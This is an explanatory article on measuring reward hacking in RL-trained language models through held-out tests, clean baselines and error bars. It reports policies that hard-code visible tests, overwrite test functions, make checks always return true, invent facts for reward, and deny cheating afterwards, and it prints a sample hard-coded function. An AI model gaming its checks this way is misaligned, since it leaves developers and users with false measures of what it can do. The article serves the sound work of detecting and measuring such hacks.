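# Held-out tests as a measure of what a reward-hacking policy can really do

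## What is the difference between a policy's training reward and its performance on the real task?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a first phase of training on text, and rely on it most for work that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Automatic scoring is cheap and fast, but the program checks only part of what the designer wanted, and training improves the model at that part.

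A *policy* is the model being trained, which takes a task and produces an answer or a series of actions. Its *training reward* is the score that reinforcement learning raises, and its *real performance* is how often it does the task as the designer intended. In a well-built training run, the two rise together. When a policy earns high reward without doing the intended task, researchers call it *reward hacking*. One way to measure the gap between reward and real performance is to score the policy on tests that it never saw and cannot influence.

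In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) traces the problem to proxies. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks that code returns the right output) for working code. Each proxy only partly tracks what people want, and training reinforces whatever scores well on it, including strategies nobody intended.

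### How training raises the reward

On a coding task, the policy receives a description of the program to write and samples an answer. It draws each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities, so the same task can yield a different program each time. The scorer runs the program against some tests and returns a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. A training run repeats this over many tasks.

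Most of the experiments on hacked policies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each task, GRPO samples a group of answers and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which is positive if the reward was above the group average and negative if it was below. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the reward on that task does not change the policy.

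### One task, two solutions

Suppose the task is to write a function, `second_largest`, that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. The task description includes three tests: `[3, 1, 2]` should give 2, `[5, 9, 4]` should give 5, and `[10, 20, 30, 40]` should give 30. The scorer gives a reward of 1 if a program passes all three and 0 otherwise. Here are two programs that a policy might submit.

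```python
# Honest solution
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]

# Hard-coded solution
def second_largest(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if numbers == [5, 9, 4]: return 5
    return 30
```

The honest program and the hard-coded program both earn a reward of 1. The honest one removes duplicates, sorts the remaining values and returns the second largest. The hard-coded one checks for two of the three test inputs and returns 30 for everything else.

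The designer has ten more tests that the policy never sees. Six use plain lists, such as `[-1, -5, -3]`, where the right answer is -3. In the other four, the largest value occurs more than once, as in `[6, 1, 6, 5]`, where the right answer is 5. None of the ten right answers is 30.

| Solution | Three visible tests | Ten held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 of 3 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 0 points |
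| Hard-coded | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100 points |

*Visible tests* are the ones the policy can read, run or earn reward on. *Held-out tests* check the same task, but the policy never sees them or earns reward from them. The *loophole* is the flaw in the scoring that makes the hack possible. Here, the scorer tries only three inputs, and the policy can read all three. The last column of the table is the *reward-performance gap*, which is training reward (or the visible pass rate) minus real performance, on the same scale. The held-out pass rate stands in for real performance, but it is only an estimate. A failed held-out test does not by itself prove a hack, because an honest attempt that mishandles repeated values would pass all three visible tests but only six of the ten held-out ones.

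Holding out whole problems from training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not help much against this hack. A policy that has learned to hard-code can read the visible tests that come with a new problem and hard-code answers to those too. Because its visible pass rate on new problems would look excellent, the evaluation has to use tests that the policy cannot access.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built something close to this example at full scale in *EvilGenie*, to measure hacking in finished models. They gave each agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Each problem came in a folder with a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the solution against them. For every problem, *EvilGenie* withholds a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent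 can view, edit and run any file in the folder, so it can hack in more ways than plain hard-coding. It can submit a solution that looks up the expected answers in the test file, or edit the testing files so that they always report a pass.

In the same study, Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with two other ways of detecting hacks, a language model that judges the agent's work and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests brought only minimal improvement. This result is about detecting hacks, so it doesn't count against using held-out tests to measure what a policy can do. A judge that correctly flags the hard-coded program above shows that the policy cheated on that attempt, but it doesn't measure how many problems of that kind the policy can solve, as held-out tests do.

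None of these definitions requires the policy to know that it is cheating, though there is evidence that some models have something like this knowledge. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task set-up. When METR asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed awareness that users would not want it. This awareness matters much less for interpreting a score than for deciding whether to trust the model, where it matters a great deal. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, states explicitly that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violates the *evaluator's* intent, whatever the model intended. The hard-coded function inflates the reward by the same amount whether the policy produced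 it knowingly or by accident.

### Why the reward curve cannot separate learning from hacking

During training, developers watch a curve of average reward over time. The curve rises whether the policy is learning the task or the hack.

Suppose that during GRPO training the policy samples eight programs for `second_largest`, of which two are honest, one is hard-coded and five crash. The three that pass get a reward of 1 and the five that crash get 0, so the average reward is 0.375. GRPO then gives each passing program an advantage of about +1.3 and each failing program about -0.8. The hard-coded program gets the same advantage as the honest ones, so training reinforces it just as strongly.

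A hack may receive a larger advantage on a harder task. If none of the eight programs solves the problem and one hard-codes the tests, only that program gets any reward, and its advantage is about +2.6. Training therefore reinforces hacks most strongly on the tasks the policy is worst at. It doesn't correct them later either, because once all eight programs in a group pass, some honestly and some not, every advantage is zero and nothing in the reward moves the policy back to the honest solution.

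A policy may also hack on tasks other than the ones where it learned to. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post, describes finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on examples of hacking in tasks where little harm could result. The rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm at stake then rose from 28% to 78%. The models learned by imitating examples, without any reward, and the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure. The result is therefore decent evidence that hacking can transfer between kinds of task, but weak evidence of how far it would transfer in a reinforcement learning run.

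Very different policies can produce the same reward curve over a training run. The figures below are invented. In each row, the policy starts by solving 20% of its tasks honestly and never hacking, and finishes with a training reward of 90%.

| What the policy learned | Honest solutions at the end | Hard-coded solutions at the end | Training reward | Real performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
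| The task | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Some of the task, and the hack | 50% | 40% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Only the hack | 20% | 70% | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| The hack, while losing ability | 5% | 85% | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

Training reward rises from 20% to 90% in all four rows, so someone who looked only at the reward curve would report the same success each time. In the last row, however, the policy is worse at the real task than it was before training. Determining which row a real run resembles requires evidence other than the training reward.

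The same problem distorts comparisons between models. NIST points out that loopholes effectively penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. If the table included an honest policy that reached only 60%, that policy would rank last of the five by training reward but second by real performance. A developer who picked the final model by reward would reject it, quite possibly in favour of the one that can do 5% of the work.

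### Hacking in deployed models

Deployed models still hack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that the testing firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 deployed models. The reported rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source for the Gemini figure and also notes that the confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. These rates measure how often a model hacks, not how well it performs, since a model that never cheats can still fail most of its tasks.

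### Two questions that are easy to run together

As the table shows, a high training reward doesn't establish how much real ability a hacking policy has, and neither does discovering the hack. A policy that hard-codes answers to 70% of its problems may have been unable to solve them, or it may have been able to solve, say, half of them but hard-coded the answers because that was shorter and earned the same reward. A held-out test scores only the program the policy submitted, not a solution it might have written under different conditions. To find out whether it could have written one, an experimenter has to change the conditions, for instance by closing the loophole and running the policy again.

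Suppressing the hack does not necessarily make the policy more capable, although people often assume that a policy that can no longer cheat during training will have to learn the task.

The policy that learned only the hack solves 20% of its tasks honestly and hard-codes answers to another 70%, so its training reward is 90%. If a developer repeats the training with a penalty that stops hard-coding completely, the policy might still solve 20% of its tasks and fail the rest. Its training reward would drop to 20% and the reward-performance gap would close, but its capability would be unchanged. Alternatively, the policy might learn to solve the problems because it can no longer hard-code answers, and reach 80% on both measures, which would also close the gap.

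A developer who counted hacks or tracked the gap between training reward and real performance would see complete success in both cases, even though the held-out pass rate is 20% in one and 80% in the other. Even the 80% needs a comparison, since the same model might have reached 85% if the loophole had never been there, so the experiments need comparison policies as well as held-out tests.

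## How is a held-out evaluation of a reward-hacking policy set up?

A held-out evaluation keeps something out of the policy's reach, which can be the tests that score an answer, the problems themselves, or the loophole. Researchers use "held-out" loosely for all of these. A policy that hacks can fail one kind of evaluation and do very well on another.

### Withholding the tests, the problems or the loophole

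The ten extra lists for `second_largest` are an example of withholding *tests*. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) withholds tests for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. In the database task, the visible tests check each query feature separately, and the held-out tests combine several features in one query. Comparing scores on the two sets is fair only if the held-out tests add no requirements, so Zhao and colleagues tested only combinations that the written specification already required. They also supplied a reference program for each task that passes both sets of tests, because otherwise a low held-out score might only mean that the tests were impossible to pass.

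An evaluator can withhold *problems* by using tasks that never appeared in training, which catches memorisation. A policy that has seen a problem many times may reproduce a working solution from memory, and that solution would pass any hidden tests but show little about how the policy would do on a new problem. New problems don't catch the hack itself, though. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, a small model learned to replace the function that ran its tests with one of its own. It was then evaluated on 113 problems outside the training set, with the test function renamed to check that the model hadn't just memorised the name. About 79% of its answers were wrong and still passed, so the scorer used in training would have given a pass rate of at least 79% on these new problems.

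An evaluator withholds the *loophole* by changing the scorer or the task so that the exploit stops working. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four models against a leaky scorer, which runs the submitted code inside a standard testing program. The code can tamper with that program, for instance by ending it early with a success signal or adding a settings file that turns failures into passes. The researchers also ran each answer through a strict scorer, used only for auditing, which calls the function in a separate process and compares its output with the expected text. When the prompt described the tricks, the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero.

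In a second experiment, the models learned about the tricks from documents in an earlier phase of training. This time the two Qwen models' strict pass rates stayed above zero, mainly because the models had hard-coded the expected outputs. The strict scorer used the same test inputs as the leaky one, so hard-coded answers still passed.

The table shows which shortcuts still score under each arrangement, assuming that every problem comes with some visible tests.

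| What the evaluator withholds | Hard-coding the visible tests | Overwriting the test function | Memorising a training problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problems | Scores | Scores | Fails |
| Only the tests | Fails | Scores | Scores |
| Only the overwriting loophole | Scores | Fails | Scores |
| All three | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An evaluator can close a loophole by rescoring old answers or by asking for new ones. Rescoring means properly grading the answers a policy gave while it could cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a number puzzle whose test file the policy can edit. Each answer gets one reward from the test file and another, never used in training, from the original puzzle. This measures how much of the reward came from real solutions, but it gives no credit for a problem the policy hacked when it could have solved it.

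Asking the policy for new answers comes closer to measuring its ability. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measure performance on their coding task with the loophole disabled. In their medical task, where the hack is to agree with a patient's wrong guess, they use questions that contain no guess. Even this can understate what a policy can do, since one with a strong tendency to write fake test functions may keep writing them when they no longer earn reward.

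### The four policies to compare

A real performance of 14% means little by itself. The problems may be hard, or the model may have solved more of them before training. Experiments on reward hacking therefore need four policies, scored on the same problems with the loophole closed:

- the *base model*, before the reinforcement learning under study;
- the *clean baseline*, which is the same model trained on the same tasks with the loophole closed;
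- the *unmitigated run*, trained with the loophole open and no safety method;
- a run with the loophole open and a safety method in force, such as a penalty on answers that a *monitor* (a classifier or judge model) flags as hacks.

Wong and colleagues compare the same four and call the first three "before training", "non-reward hacking" and "unmonitored". Each pair answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
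|---|---|
| Clean baseline and base model | Can the model learn anything from these tasks when it can't cheat? |
| Unmitigated run and base model | Did training with the loophole open leave the model better or worse than no training? |
| Clean baseline and unmitigated run | How much real performance did the loophole cost? |
| Safety method and unmitigated run | Did the method raise real performance? |
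| Safety method and clean baseline | How close does the method come to repairing the scorer? |
| Safety method and base model | Did the policy learn the task at all under the method? |

An experiment can show whether a safety method preserves learning only if the clean baseline outperforms the base model. Wong and colleagues chose tasks on which the model had room to improve with the loophole removed, and they dropped coding problems that it already solved every time.

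The need for a clean baseline also limits where researchers can use this design. To train the baseline, an experimenter has to know the loophole and be able to close it, and a developer who could do that in a real training run would close it there. Comparisons with a clean baseline therefore come mostly from experiments built around a known loophole. The reward-performance gap is easier to measure because it requires only one policy and a trustworthy held-out evaluation.

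### Gap, loss and recovery

Three formulas put numbers on these comparisons. In the second and third, each policy's name stands for its real performance.

```
gap                = training reward - real performance
loss from hacking  = clean baseline - unmitigated run
recovery           = (safety method - unmitigated run)
                     / (clean baseline - unmitigated run)
```

The figures in this example are invented.

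| Policy | Training reward | Real performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (no training) | 20% | (none) |
| Clean baseline | 32% | 30% | 2 points |
| Unmitigated run | 95% | 14% | 81 points |
| Safety method | 33% | 31% | 2 points |

The unmitigated run has a gap of 95 - 14 = 81 points. The loss from hacking is 30 - 14 = 16 points. Ten of those points are improvement the model would have made with a sound scorer, and the other six are ability it had before training and lost. The recovery is (31 - 14) / (30 - 14) = 17/16, or 106%, which is above 100% because the mitigated policy scored one point higher than the clean baseline.

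Real performance has to be reported next to the gap, because the gap alone would be misleading, as it would be for the policy that stopped hard-coding but still solved only 20% of its tasks. A safety method that taught the policy nothing in this way would have a gap of zero, which looks better than the 2 points in the table, but real performance would be 11 points lower.

Recovery can likewise make a method look better than it is. The method that taught the policy nothing still has a recovery of (20 - 14) / 16, or about 38%, because the unmitigated run fell below the base model. Recovery also becomes erratic when hacking does little damage. With a clean baseline at 30% and an unmitigated run at 29%, a method that reached 31% would have a recovery of 200%.

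When almost every policy scores close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap between visible and held-out scores is approximately the held-out failure rate, so it gives the same information as the held-out score. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents scored near the maximum on visible tests whichever model they used, while their held-out scores varied widely. One agent had almost identical visible scores under three different search strategies, with gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

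The subtraction requires two numbers on the same scale, but rewards often aren't percentages. In the coding task of Wong and colleagues, a program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. If every program compiles, an average reward of 3.35 corresponds to a pass rate of 95%, and the subtraction has to use the 95%.

The training and test problems should also be equally difficult. The base model in *Steering RL Training* solved about 20% of the training problems and about 12% of the test problems, an 8-point gap even though it hacked, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers. It's cleaner to run the flawed scorer and the sound one on the same answers, as Hu and colleagues do.

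### Why the hacking rate is a separate measurement

The *hacking rate* is the share of answers that exploit the loophole, so an experimenter has to measure it with the loophole open. Measuring real performance usually requires a second evaluation with the loophole closed. *Steering RL Training* reports both measurements. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so they needn't add up to 100. For example, a policy that hacks 79% of the time with the loophole open might solve 5% or 50% of the problems with it closed.

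A hacking rate also depends on which answers are in the denominator. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on ordinary coding benchmarks, they counted hacks only among solutions that passed the visible tests. They argue that otherwise a model that failed every visible test would appear to have a hacking rate of zero, even though it had given no evidence that it would avoid hacking. If 10 of 100 answers pass the visible tests and 8 of those are hacks, the hacking rate is 8% of all answers or 80% of the passing ones. Both figures are valid, but rates from different papers can be compared only if they use the same denominator.

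With the loophole open, a policy may write a correct solution and still replace the test function. *Steering RL Training* gives these answers their own category, "Correct; Attempted Reward Hack", and they made up 14% of the unmitigated policies' answers on the test problems. Another 79% were outright hacks, so the policies tried to override their scorer in about 93% of answers. Without the separate category, the results would understate either how often the policies were correct or how often they tried to hack.

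A correct answer earns the same reward with or without an override, so the reward does not discourage the override. With an override, the reward no longer depends on whether the solution is correct. In some runs, correct answers with an override became rarer towards the end of training, and outright hacks replaced them.

Hu and colleagues count hacks more narrowly. They confirm an answer as a hack only if a detector finds a known trick in the code, the leaky scorer passes the answer and the strict scorer fails it. The last condition excludes correct answers that contain a trick. Their hacking rate therefore counts only false passes, and it will be lower than the share of answers in which the policy tried a trick.

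Sometimes the performance score still rewards the hack. In a third task from Wong and colleagues, a model writes short biographies and earns reward for detail, accuracy and quality. The loophole is that detail counts double, and the policy exploits it by inventing facts. The performance score weights the three parts equally but still adds them together. With unmitigated training, it rose from 0.96 to 1.46 because the detail part rose from 0.30 to 0.96, even though the accuracy part fell from 0.23 to 0.11. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the hacking policy had become much better at writing biographies. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this score doesn't specifically penalise the hack.

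### How large a difference has to be

A pass rate on a finite set of problems is an estimate. If a policy answers *n* problems once each and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error is √(*p*(1 - *p*)/*n*), as Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For 1,000 problems and a 30% pass rate, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 27% to 33%. With 113 problems and the same pass rate, the standard error is 4.3 points.

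The standard error of a difference combines the errors of both policies. Suppose the invented example above used 1,000 problems. The 16-point loss then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it can't be explained by which problems happened to be in the test set. The safety method's 1-point lead over the clean baseline has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The true difference could easily be zero or negative, so a recovery of 106% is no evidence that the method beats clean training.

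This calculation ignores the fact that both policies answered the same problems and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends a *paired* comparison, which takes the difference on each problem and then averages. Suppose both policies solve 250 of the 1,000 problems, the safety-method policy alone solves 60 more, and the clean baseline alone solves 50 more. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 110 problems on which they disagree, and the standard error of the 1-point lead falls to about 1 point, half the unpaired figure but still too large to establish a lead.

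Experimenters can reduce the error further by sampling several answers to each problem. They must average the answers within each problem first, because answers to the same problem are not independent evidence. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. In an unpaired comparison, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

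All of these calculations treat the policy as fixed. But a training run also depends on its *seed*, the random starting number that determines things like the order of the problems and which answers the policy samples. Training the same model twice with different seeds produces two different policies, and an experimenter can learn little about one by measuring the other, however precisely.

Training runs that differ only in seed can score very differently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a range of 7.7 points across three such fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. This was more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested, and about three times the sampling error on 1,000 problems. In *WinDOM* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model to locate items on a computer screen, three seeds differed by only 0.4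 to 0.9 points on each of three benchmarks. Because the spread varies so much between set-ups, experimenters have to measure it in their own.

When hacking is possible, hacking rates probably vary widely between runs. In *Steering RL Training*, most runs with a safety method either suppressed the hack completely or ended up hacking in 40% to 60% of answers. An average hacking rate of 15% over three seeds could mean two runs at 0% and one at 45%. If a method fails in one run out of five, three seeds will show no failures about 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten seeds about 11% of the time. Wong and colleagues used three seeds in 2025 and ten in 2026.

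The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each policy needs roughly 16 × (spread between seeds / difference)² runs. For a spread of about 5 points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 16 seeds for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points. At that spread, two seeds per policy would be enough to detect the 16-point loss in the invented example, but too few to estimate the spread itself. Detecting the 1-point lead over the clean baseline would take about 400 seeds per policy.

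A small p-value doesn't settle this, because it may account for only one source of error. *Steering RL Training* averages 30 scores for each problem (ten answers from each of three seeds) and then runs a paired test across the problems. That handles pairing and repeated answers correctly. But if one seed raises a policy's score by the same amount on every problem, the test doesn't count that as noise. Its p-values are therefore much better evidence of how those three runs would compare on other problems than of how a fourth run would turn out. The opposite mistake is to measure only the spread between seeds on one fixed set of problems, which, as Wang points out, leaves out the luck of which problems are in the set.

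### Checklist for reading a published result

- Which of the tests, the problems and the loophole did the evaluator withhold? Could the hack from training still score?
- Do the training reward and the real performance use the same scale, and preferably the same problems?
- Does the paper give real performance for the base model and a clean baseline, or only a gap?
- Is the hacking rate a share of all answers or only of passing ones, and where do correct answers with an attempted hack go?
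- How many seeds did each policy get, and are the individual runs visible or only their average?
- Do the error bars cover variation between problems, between seeds, or both?
- Did anyone use the held-out score to pick the final model or its settings? Repeated use of this kind biases the score upwards.

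## What happens to real performance when a policy learns to hack?

As a policy learns to hack its reward, its real performance may keep rising for a time, level off, or fall below where it started. Researchers first measured this carefully in policies trained against a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers in place of those people.

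### A rise, then a fall

Comparing training reward with a true score would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, and then trained policies to raise a proxy's score. They did not train the policies on the gold score, so it could stand for real performance.

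The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

```
R(d) = d(a - b log d)
```

*R* is the gold score minus the initial policy's gold score, and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to each set-up. The distance *d* measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the square root of the *KL divergence* between the trained and initial policies. For each answer the trained policy writes, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios. Before training every ratio is 1, so *d* is 0. At *d* = 3 the divergence is 9, so a typical answer from the trained policy has become about e⁹, or 8,100, times as likely.

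The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

```
R(d)  = a d - b d log d
R'(d) = a - b log d - b = 0
log d = a/b - 1
d     = exp(a/b - 1)
```

The second derivative, -*b*/*d*, is negative, so this point is a maximum. The score there is *b* × exp(*a*/*b* - 1). The curve returns to zero at exp(*a*/*b*), which is e (about 2.7) times as far out as the peak, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

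| Distance *d* | 1 | 2 | 4.5 (peak) | 8 | 12.2 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 | -1.2 |

The peak is very sensitive to *b*. Lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the best score from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models had a lower *b* and almost the same *a*, so policies could train against them for longer before getting worse. Policy size made much less difference to where the decline began. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

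Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus an unrelated error, training would select partly for the error, so quality would rise less than the score, but under fairly mild assumptions it would still rise.

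The formula is an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits results from some methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4.

### Why hacking in code starts suddenly

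A reward model often gives a slightly longer answer a slightly higher score, so a policy can drift towards long answers in small steps. Loopholes in code tend not to give partial reward. A program that overwrites its test function gets full reward, but a failed attempt to do so gets no credit. Training therefore can't reinforce the hack until the policy happens to produce one that works.

Suppose GRPO samples a group of eight answers per task and each is a working hack with probability *p*. The chance that a group contains at least one hack is 1 - (1 - *p*)⁸, which is 0.8% when *p* is 0.1%, 7.7% when *p* is 1%, and 57% when *p* is 10%. For a long time, almost no group contains a hack to reinforce. Once hacks become a little more common, many more groups contain one, and the hacking rate can rise quickly.

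The distance *d* is a poor warning sign of this. Suppose a policy hacks in 1% of its answers, and training raises that to 100% without changing the relative frequencies of the different hacks. Each hacked answer becomes 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6, and *d* is about 2.1. On the invented curve above, the gold score would still be rising at that distance, even though every answer would be a hack. Gao and colleagues noted that a small, well-targeted change to a policy could alter its behaviour a great deal. They also warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could actively manipulate the proxy.

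Learned judges can have specific loopholes too. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy trained against a judge model that graded science answers by a rubric. The policy increasingly claimed to have met the rubric's requirements without supplying the content, and by step 600 a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to give no credit for bare claims. The policy's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, while the score of a policy with different preliminary training dropped only from 0.894 to 0.889. About half of the first policy's apparent performance therefore came from the loophole, though regrading at one point in training can't show whether its real performance had ever been higher.

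### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues tracked real performance throughout training on their number puzzle, where it is easy to measure exactly. The policy gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target using each number once. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, for example, it could write 83 - 96/6 - 10. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second contains the function that checks it. The policy returns edited versions of both files.

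The policy earns a reward when the returned test file reports a pass, and a basic reward for formatting. Its *true reward* counts only solutions to the original puzzle. An answer that passes the returned test without solving that puzzle counts as a hack.

Khalifa and colleagues used eight open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six had the same loophole but got better at the puzzle. A policy can still learn the task from an exploitable reward if it rarely or never tries the exploit.

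The researchers then added an ordinary preliminary step to the training of the models that had not learned to hack. They collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, kept the 15,599 that passed the test, and fine-tuned the models to imitate them. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the retained answers, fewer than 200, were hacks. The filter couldn't remove these hacks because they passed the test.

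After this fine-tuning, the models' hacking rate was still close to zero. During reinforcement learning, hacking rose sharply in some of them within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

Some of that resistance disappeared when a larger share of the examples were hacks. In a follow-up, Khalifa and colleagues used only 2,000 fine-tuning examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three levels, and it got there sooner when the share was larger. The 5% level had 100 hacked examples, fewer than in the original data, so the proportion of hacks probably mattered more than the number.

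Fine-tuning also affected which hack a model learned. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both failed to solve the puzzle with the target of 57. The 3B model, which had gone straight to reinforcement learning, wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to match. The 7B model, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's hacks, left the expression empty and made the checking function always return "true". In the final evaluation, all of the 3B model's hacks changed the target, and almost all of the 7B model's hacks disabled the check.

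### When real performance stopped rising and when it fell

True reward levelled off at about the time hacking began in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two policies that learned to hack without fine-tuning. It fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which hacked only after fine-tuning. At a hacking rate of 96%, at most 4% of answers can be honest solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a true reward of about 78% when Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked examples before fine-tuning, so exploiting the loophole kept it from most of the performance it could have had.

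*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimization* as the stage at which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases. By that definition, only the policies whose real performance fell were overoptimized. But a policy that levels off may still have improved less than it would have without hacking. Without a baseline run of the same model that didn't hack, it's hard to say whether hacking stopped the improvement or began because improvement had stopped. Both are plausible, since GRPO gives a hack its largest advantage when the other answers in the group fail.

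The kind of hack may also explain part of the difference. To change the target, the 3B model still has to write a valid expression and work out its value, which is part of the real task, while disabling the check requires no arithmetic. This is only a guess based on a few models, and the models whose performance fell also differed from the others in size and earlier training.

Real performance can also rise slightly while reward rises a lot. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward that checked only the format of answers to questions about charts. Reward rose 4.7-fold, but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Accuracy increased by 0.172 per unit of extra reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 when the reward also depended on the answer. Other exploitable rewards in the same study made performance systematically worse, which contradicts the common expectation that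 an imperfect reward is at worst harmless.

### Whether the hacking carries over to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues next gave three of their models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. For each problem, the model saw up to three tests and the rest stayed hidden. A monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, read each program with both sets of tests and flagged those that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not work in general. The hacking rate is the share of flagged programs among those that passed the visible tests.

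| Model | HumanEval, earlier rate | HumanEval, after reinforcement learning | LeetCodeDataset, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (base model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (base model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% | 10% |

All the reinforcement learning was on the number puzzle, where the typical hack after fine-tuning was to disable the check. On HumanEval the models hard-coded answers instead. One problem is to find the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*, and its visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The trained Qwen2.5-7B model wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. The monitor's labels agreed only moderately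 to substantially with human labels, but this agreement is probably good enough to support a rise from 3% to 38%.

These percentages don't show what happened to real performance. The hidden-test pass rate would fall if a model now hard-codes answers to problems it used to solve, but not if it hard-codes answers to problems it used to fail.

### Lost ability or unused ability

Khalifa and colleagues call the fall in true reward "unlearning", and write that some models abandon correct solutions for hacks. Their curves show that the policies submitted fewer correct solutions. But the policies could use the loophole whenever they answered, so they may have kept the ability to solve the problems and stopped using it.

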